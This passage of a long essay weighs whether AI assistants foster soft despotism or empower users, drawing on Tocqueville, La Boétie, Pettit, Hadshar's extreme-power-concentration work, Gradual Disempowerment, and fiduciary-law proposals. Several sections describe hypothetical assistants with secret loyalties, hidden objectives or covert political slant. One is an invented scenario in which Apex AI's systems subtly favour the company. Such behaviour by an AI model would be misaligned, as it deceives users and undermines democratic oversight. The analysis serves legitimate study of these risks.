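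Joanne's late-night question about her heart was like a confession in that it was private and she might not have asked a friend. But nobody required her to ask, and the assistant couldn't order her to do penance. Catholic canon law also forbids a confessor to use what he has heard to the penitent's disadvantage, even if nobody would find out, and an assistant may be under no such restriction. If it has a single memory, it could let a medical worry affect a job search. It may also learn private things without being told, because a dot with no task reads through its owner's connected apps.

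Foucault and La Boétie differ over what people could do about such power. Schachter points out in *Foucault and La Boétie* that Foucault expressly denied that voluntary servitude was the crucial problem. La Boétie believed that people have a natural love of freedom underneath their habits and can recover it by refusing to serve. Foucault thought there was no natural self to recover, because power helps make people who they are. If he is right, telling Joanne to trust her own judgement won't be enough after an assistant has influenced how she thinks about herself for ten years.

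### Guidance for one person at a time

Tocqueville imagined his guardian covering society with small, uniform rules that even the most original minds couldn't get through, but an assistant doesn't have to treat everyone alike. Chris Pang, a co-winner of a 2026 essay contest on Tocqueville and technology run by the Cosmos Institute, which funds AI builders, argues that guidance used to be either well fitted to the person or easy to spread. A private tutor can shape a pupil deeply but can't teach millions, and lessons standardised to reach millions fit each pupil badly. AI tutors could tailor their teaching to each of millions of pupils. Tailoring would also make it harder for people to find a common grievance, because Joanne and her neighbour couldn't easily compare their experiences if an operator treated them differently.

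In Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine*, a lecture, Brendan McCord says that an AI assistant combines two powers that were separate in Tocqueville's day. The state managed people's affairs while public opinion influenced their thoughts, which left some room between the two. McCord imagines Elena, a journalist who first has an assistant summarise documents and then comes to rely on it for much earlier stages of her work. Her rivals consult the same system and arrive at the same consensus, yet she feels she is thinking for herself more than ever.

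Pang worries about individual treatment, while McCord worries about uniform opinion. These worries are compatible if an assistant adapts its manner to each user but gives everyone much the same view of the world. Neither writer offers data, and Elena and Joanne are both invented.

McCord also thinks it is a mistake to focus on who owns the models and how to regulate them, because under soft despotism no single place holds the power that a constitution could divide. This seems wrong for assistants, since each has an operator that can change it for all users overnight. He wants developers to build tools that leave people more capable. That depends on companies wanting to build them, and one reader commented under the lecture that these companies grow by offering convenience, which tools that demand more effort from users work against.

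People with very different politics share the underlying worry. *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, warns that users are handing over their judgement, and argues that struggles against oppression start with people thinking critically about their own experience. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an AI far more intelligent than today's systems choosing people's dinners, partners, jobs and votes, and turning them into "happy slaves". *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes something similar inside government, where leaders keep the formal right to decide but lose the ability to shape what their decisions mean. They accept this willingly because there is more information than they can absorb. Joanne did much the same on a small scale when she approved a washing machine from options her assistant had found.

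The other winner of the Cosmos contest, who writes as A.E. Snow, argues that AI might remove a limit in Tocqueville's account. A state that treats its citizens like children still needs them to work, administer and fight, so it can't let them become too helpless. If machines can do those jobs, the state no longer has that reason to hold back. La Boétie's remedy would also become less effective, because states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes. Snow also sees reason for hope. A chess club will always need players, because its purpose is to play, and a state that no longer had to mould its citizens could protect the clubs, crafts and parishes where people learn to run things together.

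### Newman's challenge to the republicans

Newman argues in *La Boétie and Republican Liberty* that voluntary servitude is a problem for Pettit's theory. Pettit's conditions for domination describe what one party can do to another, but Newman thinks they don't explain why the weaker party goes along with it. On his reading of La Boétie, no power relationship can last without the continuing cooperation of the people under it, so the master's power consists of their obedience and is much more fragile than it looks. People never lose their freedom entirely, because they can always stop cooperating. Laws and courts can't secure that freedom on their own, since the problem starts with people's willingness to obey. Newman puts more faith in refusal, and in friendship and solidarity between equals.

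The argument works better for a whole population than for one person. If a single slave resolved to serve no more, his master would probably have him beaten. If Joanne left ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose less than a billionth of its weekly users, while she would lose all the help she was getting with her job search. Every user could have good reason to stay, and together they would sustain a power that none of them would have chosen. This is compatible with Pettit's definition, which concerns whether the operator has Joanne at its mercy. It may well have her at its mercy even if its power comes from a billion people like her.

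Newman's point is stronger against the republicans' remedies. A public record of changes to an assistant's instructions helps only if somebody reads it, and an outside body can't reverse a decision that no one complains about. If users are comfortable and have lost the habit of objecting, these safeguards may go unused.

Tocqueville saw this danger too, but he still trusted institutions and looked for ones that would suit isolated people. A free press lets someone with no powerful friends appeal to the whole nation, and courts have to hear even the humblest person who brings a case. He also wanted private citizens to form associations large enough to resist government pressure. An association of users could threaten to leave together, which would worry an operator far more than Joanne leaving alone.

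### When relying on an adviser becomes servitude

One objection is that Joanne already relies on her doctor's knowledge of cardiology, the map in her phone and the engineers who designed the bridges along her delivery routes, and she can do far more as a result. This is the ordinary division of labour, and nobody thinks it makes her a servant. If soft despotism just meant that people depend on others for things they could in principle do themselves, everyone in a modern society would already live under it.

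The objection defeats any argument that treats dependence as bad in itself, but Tocqueville didn't make that argument. As Halikias notes, he thought people always have to accept some authority in intellectual and moral matters. So anyone who holds his view needs a way to tell harmless reliance from harmful reliance.

McCord suggests judging help by its purpose. A good teacher prepares pupils to manage without him, while a tutelary power is content for people to need it forever. This distinction captures what Tocqueville disliked, but it is too strict as a general test. It would count against dentists, who expect patients to keep coming back and don't teach them to treat their own teeth.

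A more useful test, drawn from the study of how governments delegate, is whether people can monitor the institution they give power to, assess its performance and take the power back. Democracies give a good deal of power to central banks and constitutional courts, whose members voters don't elect. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), this works because those who delegate can do all three. The arrangement breaks down if the institution comes to understand them much better than they understand it.

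Joanne's doctor passes this test, even though Joanne can't judge medicine herself, because independent people can check the doctor's advice and she can act on what they find. Licensing boards, other doctors and the courts do much of the checking for her, and she can get a second opinion or go elsewhere.

Joanne can judge her assistant's advice on some tasks but not on others. If it picks a bad washing machine, she will find out when the machine breaks, and she can look up other models and prices herself. But she may never learn about a job opening that it left out. If it tells her which of two judges to vote for, she will probably never know whether she chose the better one. Newspapers and parties have long told people how to vote, and following their advice isn't servitude. But they publish their endorsements, so opponents can attack them and readers can learn which way each paper leans.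 Nobody else sees what Joanne's assistant tells her unless she shows them.

Joanne could forget everything she knows about washing machines and be no less independent. But she can't safely hand over the skills of knowing what she wants, noticing when advice has gone wrong and finding a better adviser. Researchers can measure whether people lose these skills by using assistants. This loss is especially worth watching for because people can ask an assistant, unlike a dentist or a map, to judge their other advisers. Joanne might ask hers which doctor to trust, then whether the local paper is biased, and eventually whether she should switch to a competitor's assistant. By then the assistant's operator would have influence over the judgement that is supposed to keep it in check. She could still get an outside opinion from a friend, a union or a consumer magazine if she thought to look for one.

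## The view that assistants could help a few people take political control

La Boétie thought a tyrant would fall if the millions of people who helped him stopped. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI worry that a ruler could one day manage without that help. They fear that a handful of people could make all the important decisions about the future, and that nobody else could stop them. Their argument is mostly about machines replacing workers, soldiers and officials, and assistants like Joanne's are a small part of it. But an assistant that millions of people consult could affect whether they notice what is happening in time to resist it.

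*Extreme power concentration* (2025) is a broad introduction to this view. Rose Hadshar, who works at the research organisation Forethought, wrote it for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle large problems. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post announcing the article, she calls it an interim overview of a subject that few people have studied for long. People who share her concern disagree about whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is more likely to take power, and some think power could gradually shift to a few people without anyone aiming for it.

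### Three routes to concentrated power

Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade a lot of people that it is good, or at least acceptable. Hadshar expects AI to remove this limit, because whoever can pay for enough computing power could run millions of AI workers that wouldn't have to approve of the project. This depends on AI becoming much more capable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she says that if AI stopped improving, she would expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but not an unprecedented amount.

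One of Hadshar's three routes is a power grab, in which a group uses AI to seize an existing institution such as a government. A head of state might order developers to train military systems to obey him personally instead of the law. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person or a small group. Coups have sometimes needed very few soldiers. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Hadshar explains that a small force can win if the rest of the army believes it has already won, so control over information can matter more than troop numbers.

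Wealth could also give a few people political control without a coup. If governments got most of their revenue from AI companies and little from taxes on wages, they would have less reason to look after the public. Hadshar compares this with countries that depend on oil. She estimates that oil provides about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. It may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because oil never supplied most of its revenue. If the second explanation is right, strong institutions alone may not protect democracy in a country that gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

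Assistants could help a few people take control mainly through what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. This could happen unintentionally, because AI might develop too fast for people to follow or the best systems might be available only to the powerful. It could also be deliberate. Powerful people could run personalised lobbying campaigns, and companies could train the advisers people rely on so that they favour the company. An adviser could also acquire this bias by accident, if nobody at the company considered how training might cause it.

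Hadshar doubts that epistemic interference would lead to extreme concentration of power by itself. She worries most about the three routes in combination, because a group that seized a government could direct money and information to itself, wealth buys political influence, and a confused public can't organise against the government or the wealthy. Suppose a government proposes a heavy tax on AI companies, and the companies' assistants persuade enough voters that it would ruin the country. The companies then keep the money and can spend some of it on influencing the next political debate.

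### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and five colleagues published in January 2025, describes how people could lose control even if nobody tries to take it from them. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The researchers think a less visible influence may matter even more. Firms, governments and cultures have always needed people to work and think for them, so they could not neglect people's interests entirely.

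In their example, people can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and can afford it mainly because they do useful work themselves. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers unless governments redistributed it, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

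The researchers make a similar argument about ideas. Beliefs and customs have needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their own communities tended to die out too, which limited the harm they could do. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read. The researchers expect people to experience culture increasingly through AI intermediaries that choose and interpret it for them, and think that taking part in some areas of culture without one could become as impractical as dealing with the legal system without a lawyer.

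Competition would push institutions to hand decisions to AI even if their leaders had doubts. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that let AI make them faster. Joanne and her colleagues can threaten to stop work as long as the freight company needs them to plan its routes. If software planned the routes, they could still complain, but the company would lose nothing if they stopped.

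Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, offers pensioners as a counterexample, since most do no paid work but still vote, and politicians court them. Hadshar agrees that people have political rights for reasons other than economic usefulness, but she doesn't trust those reasons to hold by themselves, partly because most people in the world still don't live in democracies. Pensioners also live in states that depend on other people's work, so we can't infer from their situation what would happen in a state that depended on almost nobody's work. No such state has existed, so the evidence about it is indirect.

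Kulveit and his colleagues think that AI systems themselves could end up with the power, whereas Hadshar writes about a small group of people having it. She says she made this distinction to simplify the analysis and doesn't consider it very important. Joanne might lose her say to an operator that planned it or to a collection of systems that nobody directs, and she might not be able to tell which.

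### A merger that both companies' advisers defend

Hadshar illustrates her case with an invented scenario. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. Its rivals, some of them in China, do the same within months. The American government, afraid of losing, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

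By 2032 Apex plans to merge with another company, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company control of 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI systems. The president proposes to block the merger. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict that blocking it would let China overtake the United States and lead to economic collapse. Citizens who ask their personal AI advisers about the merger get persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models. Apex's systems on the council have been subtly favouring the company, but less advanced models can't detect this. The president's proposal fails with little public attention.

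On most questions, a user could catch a biased assistant by asking one run by a competing company. But this wouldn't help with questions about a merger that both companies want. When companies share an interest, such as keeping taxes on AI companies low, their assistants could all mislead the user in the same direction, even if the companies never made an agreement.

The advisers don't save the merger by themselves. Most people in the scenario already want to beat China, and the official forecasts support that goal, so the advisers only have to settle doubts. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could take over the council by force but don't need to, because their systems draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options. Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised. It shows how these events could fit together, but it isn't evidence that they are likely.

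### How an assistant could lead to political control

Several things would have to happen for today's assistants to help a few people take political control, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps. The best supported step is wide adoption, which ChatGPT has already reached. But people who ask it for recipes don't necessarily rely on it to understand politics. Qureshi cites research from a few years ago which found that most people still got their news from mainstream sources. Hadshar expects this to change as people use AI systems "as intermediaries between themselves and the world", because they won't be able to keep up otherwise. Widespread reliance on assistants for understanding politics is still a forecast.

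These assistants would also have to run on a small number of underlying models. This is partly true already, though it is uncertain how many competing models will survive. Hadshar notes that only a few companies develop the most advanced systems because development costs so much. She cites an estimate that Elon Musk's company xAI spent $480 million training Grok 4. Even competing models may give similar advice. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, that people who rely on similarly tuned models may come to express a narrower range of ideas.

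For an assistant to help a few people take political control, its advice would also have to favour somebody on a public question. Hadshar gives Grok as an example of an open attempt to make an AI system follow a political agenda. Hidden bias is harder to establish. Researchers have trained models to have hidden objectives, but Hadshar describes these as very basic and easy to detect. A covert political slant in a popular assistant is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't show that one exists.

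Such a slant wouldn't have to be large. Suppose half the voters in Joanne's district ask the same assistant about the school levy, and 2% of those who ask switch from yes to no because of its answer. That changes 1% of all votes and moves the margin by 2 percentage points. It's a separate question whether an assistant could have even this much effect outside persuasion experiments.

Users might also discount advice they expect to be biased. Qureshi doubts that the average person would trust ChatGPT to be impartial about OpenAI. Hadshar replies that people believe a lot of what they read on the internet, because they have developed habits for deciding what to trust there. She worries more about an assistant with a slight bias than about one with an extreme bias, which people might stop using.

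Journalists and judges could still expose the slant if they got their information elsewhere, so newsrooms, courts and government offices would have to use the same advisers. Hadshar thinks such groups may be a more important check on power than the public as a whole, and she expects the pace of change to force them to use AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a related shift in government, which they believe is already visible to some degree. When a state buys an advanced model, it also gets the rules the developer built in, so some authority over public values passes from elected officials to the company. It is plausible that journalists and courts will depend on these systems so heavily that they stop being a check, but this has not been observed.

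Finally, the people who stood to lose would have to fail to organise, which is the most conjectural step. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest one way it could happen. Government agencies tend to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the issue. If assistants write everybody's letters, such a letter no longer shows this. Joanne and thousands of others could sincerely object to a merger, and officials might be unable to tell how strongly any of them felt.

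In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar says she found "surprisingly little analysis" of how epistemic interference could happen concretely, how much it matters or how to stop it. She hopes she missed some good work but thinks it more likely that not much exists. She also suspects that epistemic interference could have an early point of no return, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest.

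Someone can accept the early steps without accepting the whole path. A reader might take wide use and a small number of models as given, then put the chance of hidden bias at 50 per cent, the chance that journalists and officials would then depend on the same advisers at 40 per cent, and the chance that resistance would then fail at 20 per cent, which gives the whole path a 4 per cent chance. But these chances affect one another, since people are less likely to organise if reporters, officials and advisers all tell them there is nothing to worry about. Raising the chance of failed resistance to 60 per cent for this reason would bring the total to 12 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer can depend on the step with the least evidence.

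### Why people who would lose might not resist

Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most of today's rich and powerful. Qureshi asks why such a large majority wouldn't win. Hadshar agrees that a broad coalition should be possible, and that people would fight hard if they could easily see what was happening and had no more pressing concerns. But she thinks events might move too fast for institutions that evolved to work at human speed. People might also be preoccupied with war or unemployment, and might struggle to tell a permanent loss of power from ordinary corruption and deals between business elites.

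Others might see the danger and accept it. If AI made all owners of capital far richer, some might give up political influence for the money. Hadshar imagines an America where elections continue but nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best state handouts wins. The parties choose their candidates with help from AI systems run by big technology companies, and these systems favour people who approve of the companies. A small group settles foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. This resembles rule by Tocqueville's mild guardian, except that voters no longer choose who really governs them.

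Most of these reasons why resistance might fail could apply to any slow, complicated threat. Hadshar points out that societies have a long history of designing checks on power. AI could also help people resist. She wants the public to have tools for checking facts and making forecasts, and legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have very good AI systems. But if these systems came from the companies they were meant to check, they could add to the problem, so someone independent would need to be able to inspect them.

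Government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for executives to take power, but it might make it easier for officials to do so. Even if the state controlled a company's assistant, someone might still be able to use it to manipulate voters.

### Whether power would stay distributed anyway

Power might stay distributed even if no one makes a special effort to keep it that way. Hadshar accepts that AI may never become good enough at persuasion or AI research to give anyone a decisive lead. If companies remain competitive, ordinary people may keep getting better assistants, which could narrow the gap between them and the powerful. Governments may also regulate AI in time, and people who want to seize power may hesitate to use an AI system that might turn on them.

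Forecasts of the automation behind her argument vary widely. In one survey she cites, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance of fully automating human labour by 2116. The survey predates the agents of 2026, but a gap of nearly 70 years between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that neither date deserves much weight.

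Hadshar doesn't think concentration requires one company to pull far ahead. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she says a head of state could get personally loyal systems from several competing suppliers, and the executives of several equally advanced companies could hold too much power as a group. She also thinks epistemic interference may matter more if AI advances slowly, because its effects take time to build up. Sceptics who expect slow progress can therefore dismiss her most dramatic scenarios more easily than the worry about biased advisers. That worry is weaker if operators have different interests and users compare their assistants' advice.

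### When concentration becomes a catastrophe

Concentrated power can be unjust without being catastrophic. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine how AI could lead to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. They conclude that concentration of power isn't enough by itself to show that any of these would happen. Anyone who claims it would lead to catastrophe has to explain how the influence would become harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail. They don't consider wide access to powerful AI automatically safe either, since it may be harder to monitor.

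Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as people losing both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it. They therefore separate how much influence people have at a given time, on a notional scale from 0 to 1, from the probability Q that people will keep or regain it after some hazardous development. The chance of permanent loss is 1 − Q. For example, a population might have an influence of only 0.1 today but a Q of 0.9, because it still has courts and opposition parties that could restore its influence, so its chance of permanent loss would be 10 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either quantity and offer the scale only as a way of thinking.

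Voters who found out that an operator had slanted its assistant's advice on a school levy could hold another vote, switch assistants or demand a new law. The argument that assistants could permanently disempower people also depends on voters never finding out, or finding out too late to do anything about it.

Hadshar gives several reasons why a regime that relied on AI might be unusually hard to remove. If machines did all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings would have little effect. AI systems could preserve a ruler's values after his death, and a regime that controlled the whole world would have no rivals to defeat it. But in the 80,000 Hours interview she says that she is generally sceptical that anything will last forever, and that extreme concentration would be bad even if it lasted only ten years. Republican political theorists would agree, since they object to unchecked power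 however long it lasts. Still, whether people could eventually recover matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to work on this problem or on preventing human extinction.

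## The view that a loyal assistant gives ordinary people more power

If a rich woman lost her job, her lawyer would read the severance offer, her secretary would deal with the forms, and a doctor she knew socially might talk to her about her heart late at night. Joanne has never had such help, though the organisations she deals with always have. Her employer has lawyers, her landlord has a property manager, and the officials who decide on her unemployment benefit know the rules far better than she does. Defenders of assistants can therefore use the republicans' worry as an argument for them. They can say that Joanne was already at the mercy of people who knew more than she did, and that an assistant that takes her side gives her some of the antipower that Pettit wanted for the weak.

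OpenAI sells its agents in much the same terms. Altman compares them to a chief of staff, suggesting that subscribers can have help that only executives and politicians used to have. In the company's examples, a dot asks a shop for a refund and looks for a cheaper internet deal. These examples show what OpenAI wants customers to expect, and the product may not match them.

### Cheap expertise

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Hall extends the argument to politics. He starts with the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who credited the printing press with making modern democracy possible because it multiplied copies of any work at little expense. Print made information cheap, and Hall thinks AI can do the same for intelligence, since it can find information, analyse it and help people understand it.

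He wants everyone to have a tireless delegate. It would follow council and school board meetings, flag decisions that affect its owner, file paperwork with government agencies, claim benefits she has never got round to applying for, and track what her representatives do between elections. Joanne asked about the school levy when it was already on her ballot. A delegate could have told her months earlier, while the school board was still deciding how much to ask for.

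Hall's evidence that informed voters get better government comes from research on newspapers. Snyder and Strömberg found that where the American press covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about the candidates and voted less along party lines, and legislators worked harder. Hall thinks AI could multiply these effects, but he is arguing by analogy and gives no measurements of what people have gained by using assistants.

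Some of the promised gains are also more certain than others. If Joanne is entitled to a benefit and would never have claimed it, an assistant that fills in the form leaves her better off. The outcome of a dispute with her landlord over a deposit is harder to predict, because the landlord can use an assistant too. If he already had a lawyer and she had nobody, cheap help should narrow the gap, but two equally good assistants might only lengthen the correspondence without helping either side. A fair test would give some tenants an assistant and others ordinary advice, then compare how much of their deposits they got back.

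Hall's own research also found problems. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read plenty of the party's website but very little from established newspapers. In another experiment, AI gave shareholders much the same voting advice as professional advisers, but small changes to a proposal's wording could reverse the AI's advice. Agents also drifted from their original values as they worked, and those given repetitive, grinding tasks more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists. Hall thinks researchers can fix such faults by testing agents where mistakes do little damage.

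### Whether outsourcing thought makes people weaker

Tocqueville would have worried that people with this much help would forget how to manage without it. In 2018, when assistants could do little more than search, schedule and send messages, the philosopher John Danaher discussed a similar worry in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*. He took it from the writer Nicholas Carr, who cites an experiment with a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. People whose software showed them the permitted moves solved it faster at first. Those without the prompts eventually made fewer wrong moves, and eight months later they remembered better how to solve it.

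Danaher accepts that people get worse at tasks they hand over, but he doesn't think this settles whether they should hand them over. He tried to track his spending, hated it and gave up. Then his bank's software began doing it for him, and he saved more money, even though he no longer kept a mental account of what he spent. He would avoid using an assistant when the task is worth doing for its own sake, the loss of skill is likely to spread to other tasks, and the practical benefit is small.

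He also cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir that bears on people in Joanne's position. It suggests that people short of money or time devote so much attention to the shortage that they think less well about everything else. One study linked low income to deficits of up to 15 IQ points. An assistant that took over some of the paperwork could leave such people more time and attention for the problem itself. If so, those who seem to have the least attention to spare may benefit most from handing over some of their thinking.

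Danaher then asks whether assistants threaten autonomy, using three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz. People must be able to understand the reasons for their choice, have enough worthwhile options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. An assistant can help with the second condition by cutting 400 washing machines down to five. It needn't violate the first if Joanne has good reasons to rely on it.

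The third condition worries Danaher more, because commercial companies build most assistants and could shape users' choices for profit. He replies that the Church once had a more pervasive and restrictive influence over ordinary Europeans, that people know whom to blame when a few famous companies control the technology, and that users can choose smaller, more specialised tools. But people can blame a company only after somebody notices the manipulation, and an assistant that does everything makes specialised tools less attractive. Danaher accepts that individuals can't deal with every risk of manipulation alone and that some regulation is necessary.

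### Agents that work only for their users

The argument that an assistant empowers people depends on its loyalty, meaning that it acts for Joanne even when her interests conflict with the operator's or a seller's. Hall proposes testing this by seeing whether her agent, if asked to file a complaint against the company that built the model it runs on, would do what she asked or what the company wanted.

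Kapoor and colleagues contrast platform agents, which serve the companies that control them, with "agent advocates", which would act only for their users. An advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, so the user could see and control what it did with their data. If Joanne wanted a washing machine, her advocate would negotiate with an agent that openly represented the shop. Buyers and sellers would still need a service to match them, but advocates could watch that service for abuses and switch to another more easily than people can.

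Advocates could also help people act together. Kapoor and colleagues think users rarely organise against platforms because it takes too much effort, and agents could do some of the coordinating. That would partly address Tocqueville's fear that isolated people can turn only to the central power. Joanne's advocate might find the other drivers and planners who lost their jobs when the depot closed and help them challenge the severance terms together.

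Such agents need capable models that no platform can withdraw, so Kapoor and colleagues want models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In 2025, the best models of this kind came from companies such as Meta and Google, which might forbid uses that threatened their business, or from Chinese companies subject to the Communist Party's rules. The researchers want democracies to fund public alternatives and affordable computing power, because they expect that phones and laptops will not be able to run the best agents for some time.

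Regulators would also have to stop platforms from shutting advocates out, as Amazon did to Meta's agent, and make sure that users could take their data elsewhere. Agents would need common languages to deal with one another, and credentials showing what they can do and who is responsible for them. Kapoor and colleagues propose clearinghouses to secure transactions and catch agents that collude or deceive. They don't expect these to become new platforms, because each clearinghouse would do only one job, while a platform bundles many. But a business that starts with one job can take on others, as Amazon did after it began as a bookseller, so somebody would have to stop the clearinghouses from expanding.

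Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the technical problem of making an agent reliably loyal. A company that starts out selling such agents faces the same temptations as other companies and may change course once it has enough users. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient. The researchers answer that loyalty is a matter of degree, so partial progress would still help. They also think agents have better prospects than earlier challengers to the platforms, because an agent can work across several closed services without waiting for everyone to leave them.

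### Help without steering

*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma that people would face even if they could choose among assistants. People today have to make more decisions than they can handle well. If they refuse help from AI, they may become ineffective, especially when competing with people who accept it, and so lose what Koralus calls agency. If they accept it, they may lose autonomy, because the system's framing and recommendations start to set their priorities. Koralus is a philosopher at Oxford, and the Cosmos Institute funded his work on this.

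Nudges might seem to avoid this problem. A nudge influences people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options, as when an employer enrols everyone in a pension plan but lets them opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges partly because every choice has to be presented somehow, and he thinks AI could tailor them to each person. Koralus replies that a health agency may want to show someone a gruesome warning about soda, but hardly anyone would buy an agent that did this to them against their wishes. Personalised nudges of that sort make sense only if someone other than the user controls the agent.

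He also thinks central guidance makes a society slower to learn. Science and markets correct mistakes because many people try different things and respond to what happens. A nudge relies on somebody's model of how the world works, and that model may go out of date. Employees with final-salary pensions could safely accept what they got without thinking about it. When pension rules changed, the same habit left them unprepared. An assistant that filtered everybody's decisions through one model of the world could cause this problem in many parts of life at once.

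Koralus's remedy is an assistant that acts like a good philosophy tutor. It would ask questions that help the user reach a judgement she would still hold after considering other relevant questions, a state he calls "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. He gives the example of a hungry person in a hurry who orders fish and vegetables, and would order the same after careful thought. If the delivery app shows her what is most popular today, she may choose that instead for fear of missing out, a reason she wouldn't defend on reflection. A tutor-like assistant would help her keep to reasons she could defend. Users would own these systems, keep them private, and choose between sets of questions developed by different communities.

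This would suit Joanne's job search, where it might help to be asked whether she wants to stay in freight at all. She is less likely to want a Socratic dialogue when she is choosing a washing machine. Koralus allows for this, since he wants the system to keep mental effort low and doesn't think people must consider every possible question. Whoever picks the questions can also influence the answers, which is a harder problem. Koralus recognises this and says the questioner must itself be seeking the truth, because a sophist can look much like a philosopher. His remedy therefore also depends on the assistant having no hidden purpose.

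### The law of loyalty

The law already deals with experts whose clients can't check their work. Lawyers, trustees and many financial advisers are fiduciaries, which means they must put their client's interests ahead of their own in the matters entrusted to them. A fiduciary who secretly profits from a client's trust breaks that duty.

The Yale law professor Jack Balkin wants to extend this idea to digital companies. He calls them "information fiduciaries", meaning people or businesses that have "taken on special duties" regarding information they obtain through a relationship (quoted in Haupt, 2020, *Platforms as Trustees*). His reasons apply even more clearly to assistants than to the social networks and search engines he had in mind. In *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, Balkin warns that a company's ideology, or its ties to those with money or political agendas, can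 distort the advice it gives in ways that are hard to notice.

Khan and Pozen (2019) offer the best-known criticism in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Most large American technology companies were incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders. If Facebook earns its money by collecting data and selling advertising, its directors can't easily be loyal to both users and shareholders. Khan and Pozen wrote that the proposal would solve at most a small fraction of the problem, and only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", undermining the principles of fiduciary law, or both (quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, 2021).

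Balkin replied that directors have to pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would comply with it as they do with laws on pollution or fraud, and shareholders would have no right to demand otherwise. This seems right as a matter of law. Investment managers, for example, owe duties to their clients even when shareholders own the firm. But the statute wouldn't remove the financial incentive to break it, so a duty of loyalty would do little to protect Joanne unless somebody could detect a breach.

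Khan and Pozen also worry that the idea encourages complacency about the structural power of platforms. Mark Zuckerberg appeared to endorse the proposal in an interview, according to the Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*. A dominant company might well prefer a duty to behave better over a law that broke it up, though his approval doesn't prove that the proposal is weak. Balkin has said he wants fiduciary duties to work alongside competition law and other regulation.

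Courts may not create such a duty on their own. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, written during the same debate, points out that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary. It says the idea's value is as a model for legislation.

### New proposals for AI agents

Balkin started from companies that collect information, but an assistant also advises people and acts for them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, and finds that AI developers have neglected loyalty. Companies train assistants to be helpful, but an assistant can follow Joanne's instructions efficiently and still favour somebody else. The operator's standing instructions are a particular concern because they may be secret and may conflict with the user's requests. The paper recommends training agents to be loyal to the user except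 where this would break the law. Joanne's agent could then argue hard for her in a job application but couldn't invent a qualification.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases a duty of loyalty on how assistants present themselves. Unlike a hammer, a system that sounds like a trusted adviser invites people to treat it as one, and the companies that design and deploy it can bear the duty. When a conflict of interest arises, the assistant would have to disclose it, remove it or decline to advise. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding to anyone who asked about small-business loans. The test would be whether a reasonable person would think the assistant was compromised.

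Lange (2026) makes the most detailed of these proposals in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. In his view, a developer takes on the duty by building a system that seems attentive to users and encourages them to rely on it, and a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel that duty. Unlike a teacher or a doctor, a developer can set and rewrite the terms of the relationship alone, by changing the assistant's memory, personality or goals at any time. Lange thinks the duty would normally apply to a general-purpose assistant that someone uses for months and trusts with personal information. The developer would then owe its users care, good faith and candour as well as loyalty.

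He also finds conflicts of interest where no advertiser is involved. A company that trains its assistant partly on engagement or customer retention has a reason to keep Joanne talking when she would be better off going to bed. His account may not cover a model that she downloads and runs herself, since there may be no company left in control. If her agent advocate were such a model, she would have to rely on the software and on whoever had checked it.

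### A washing machine whose seller pays

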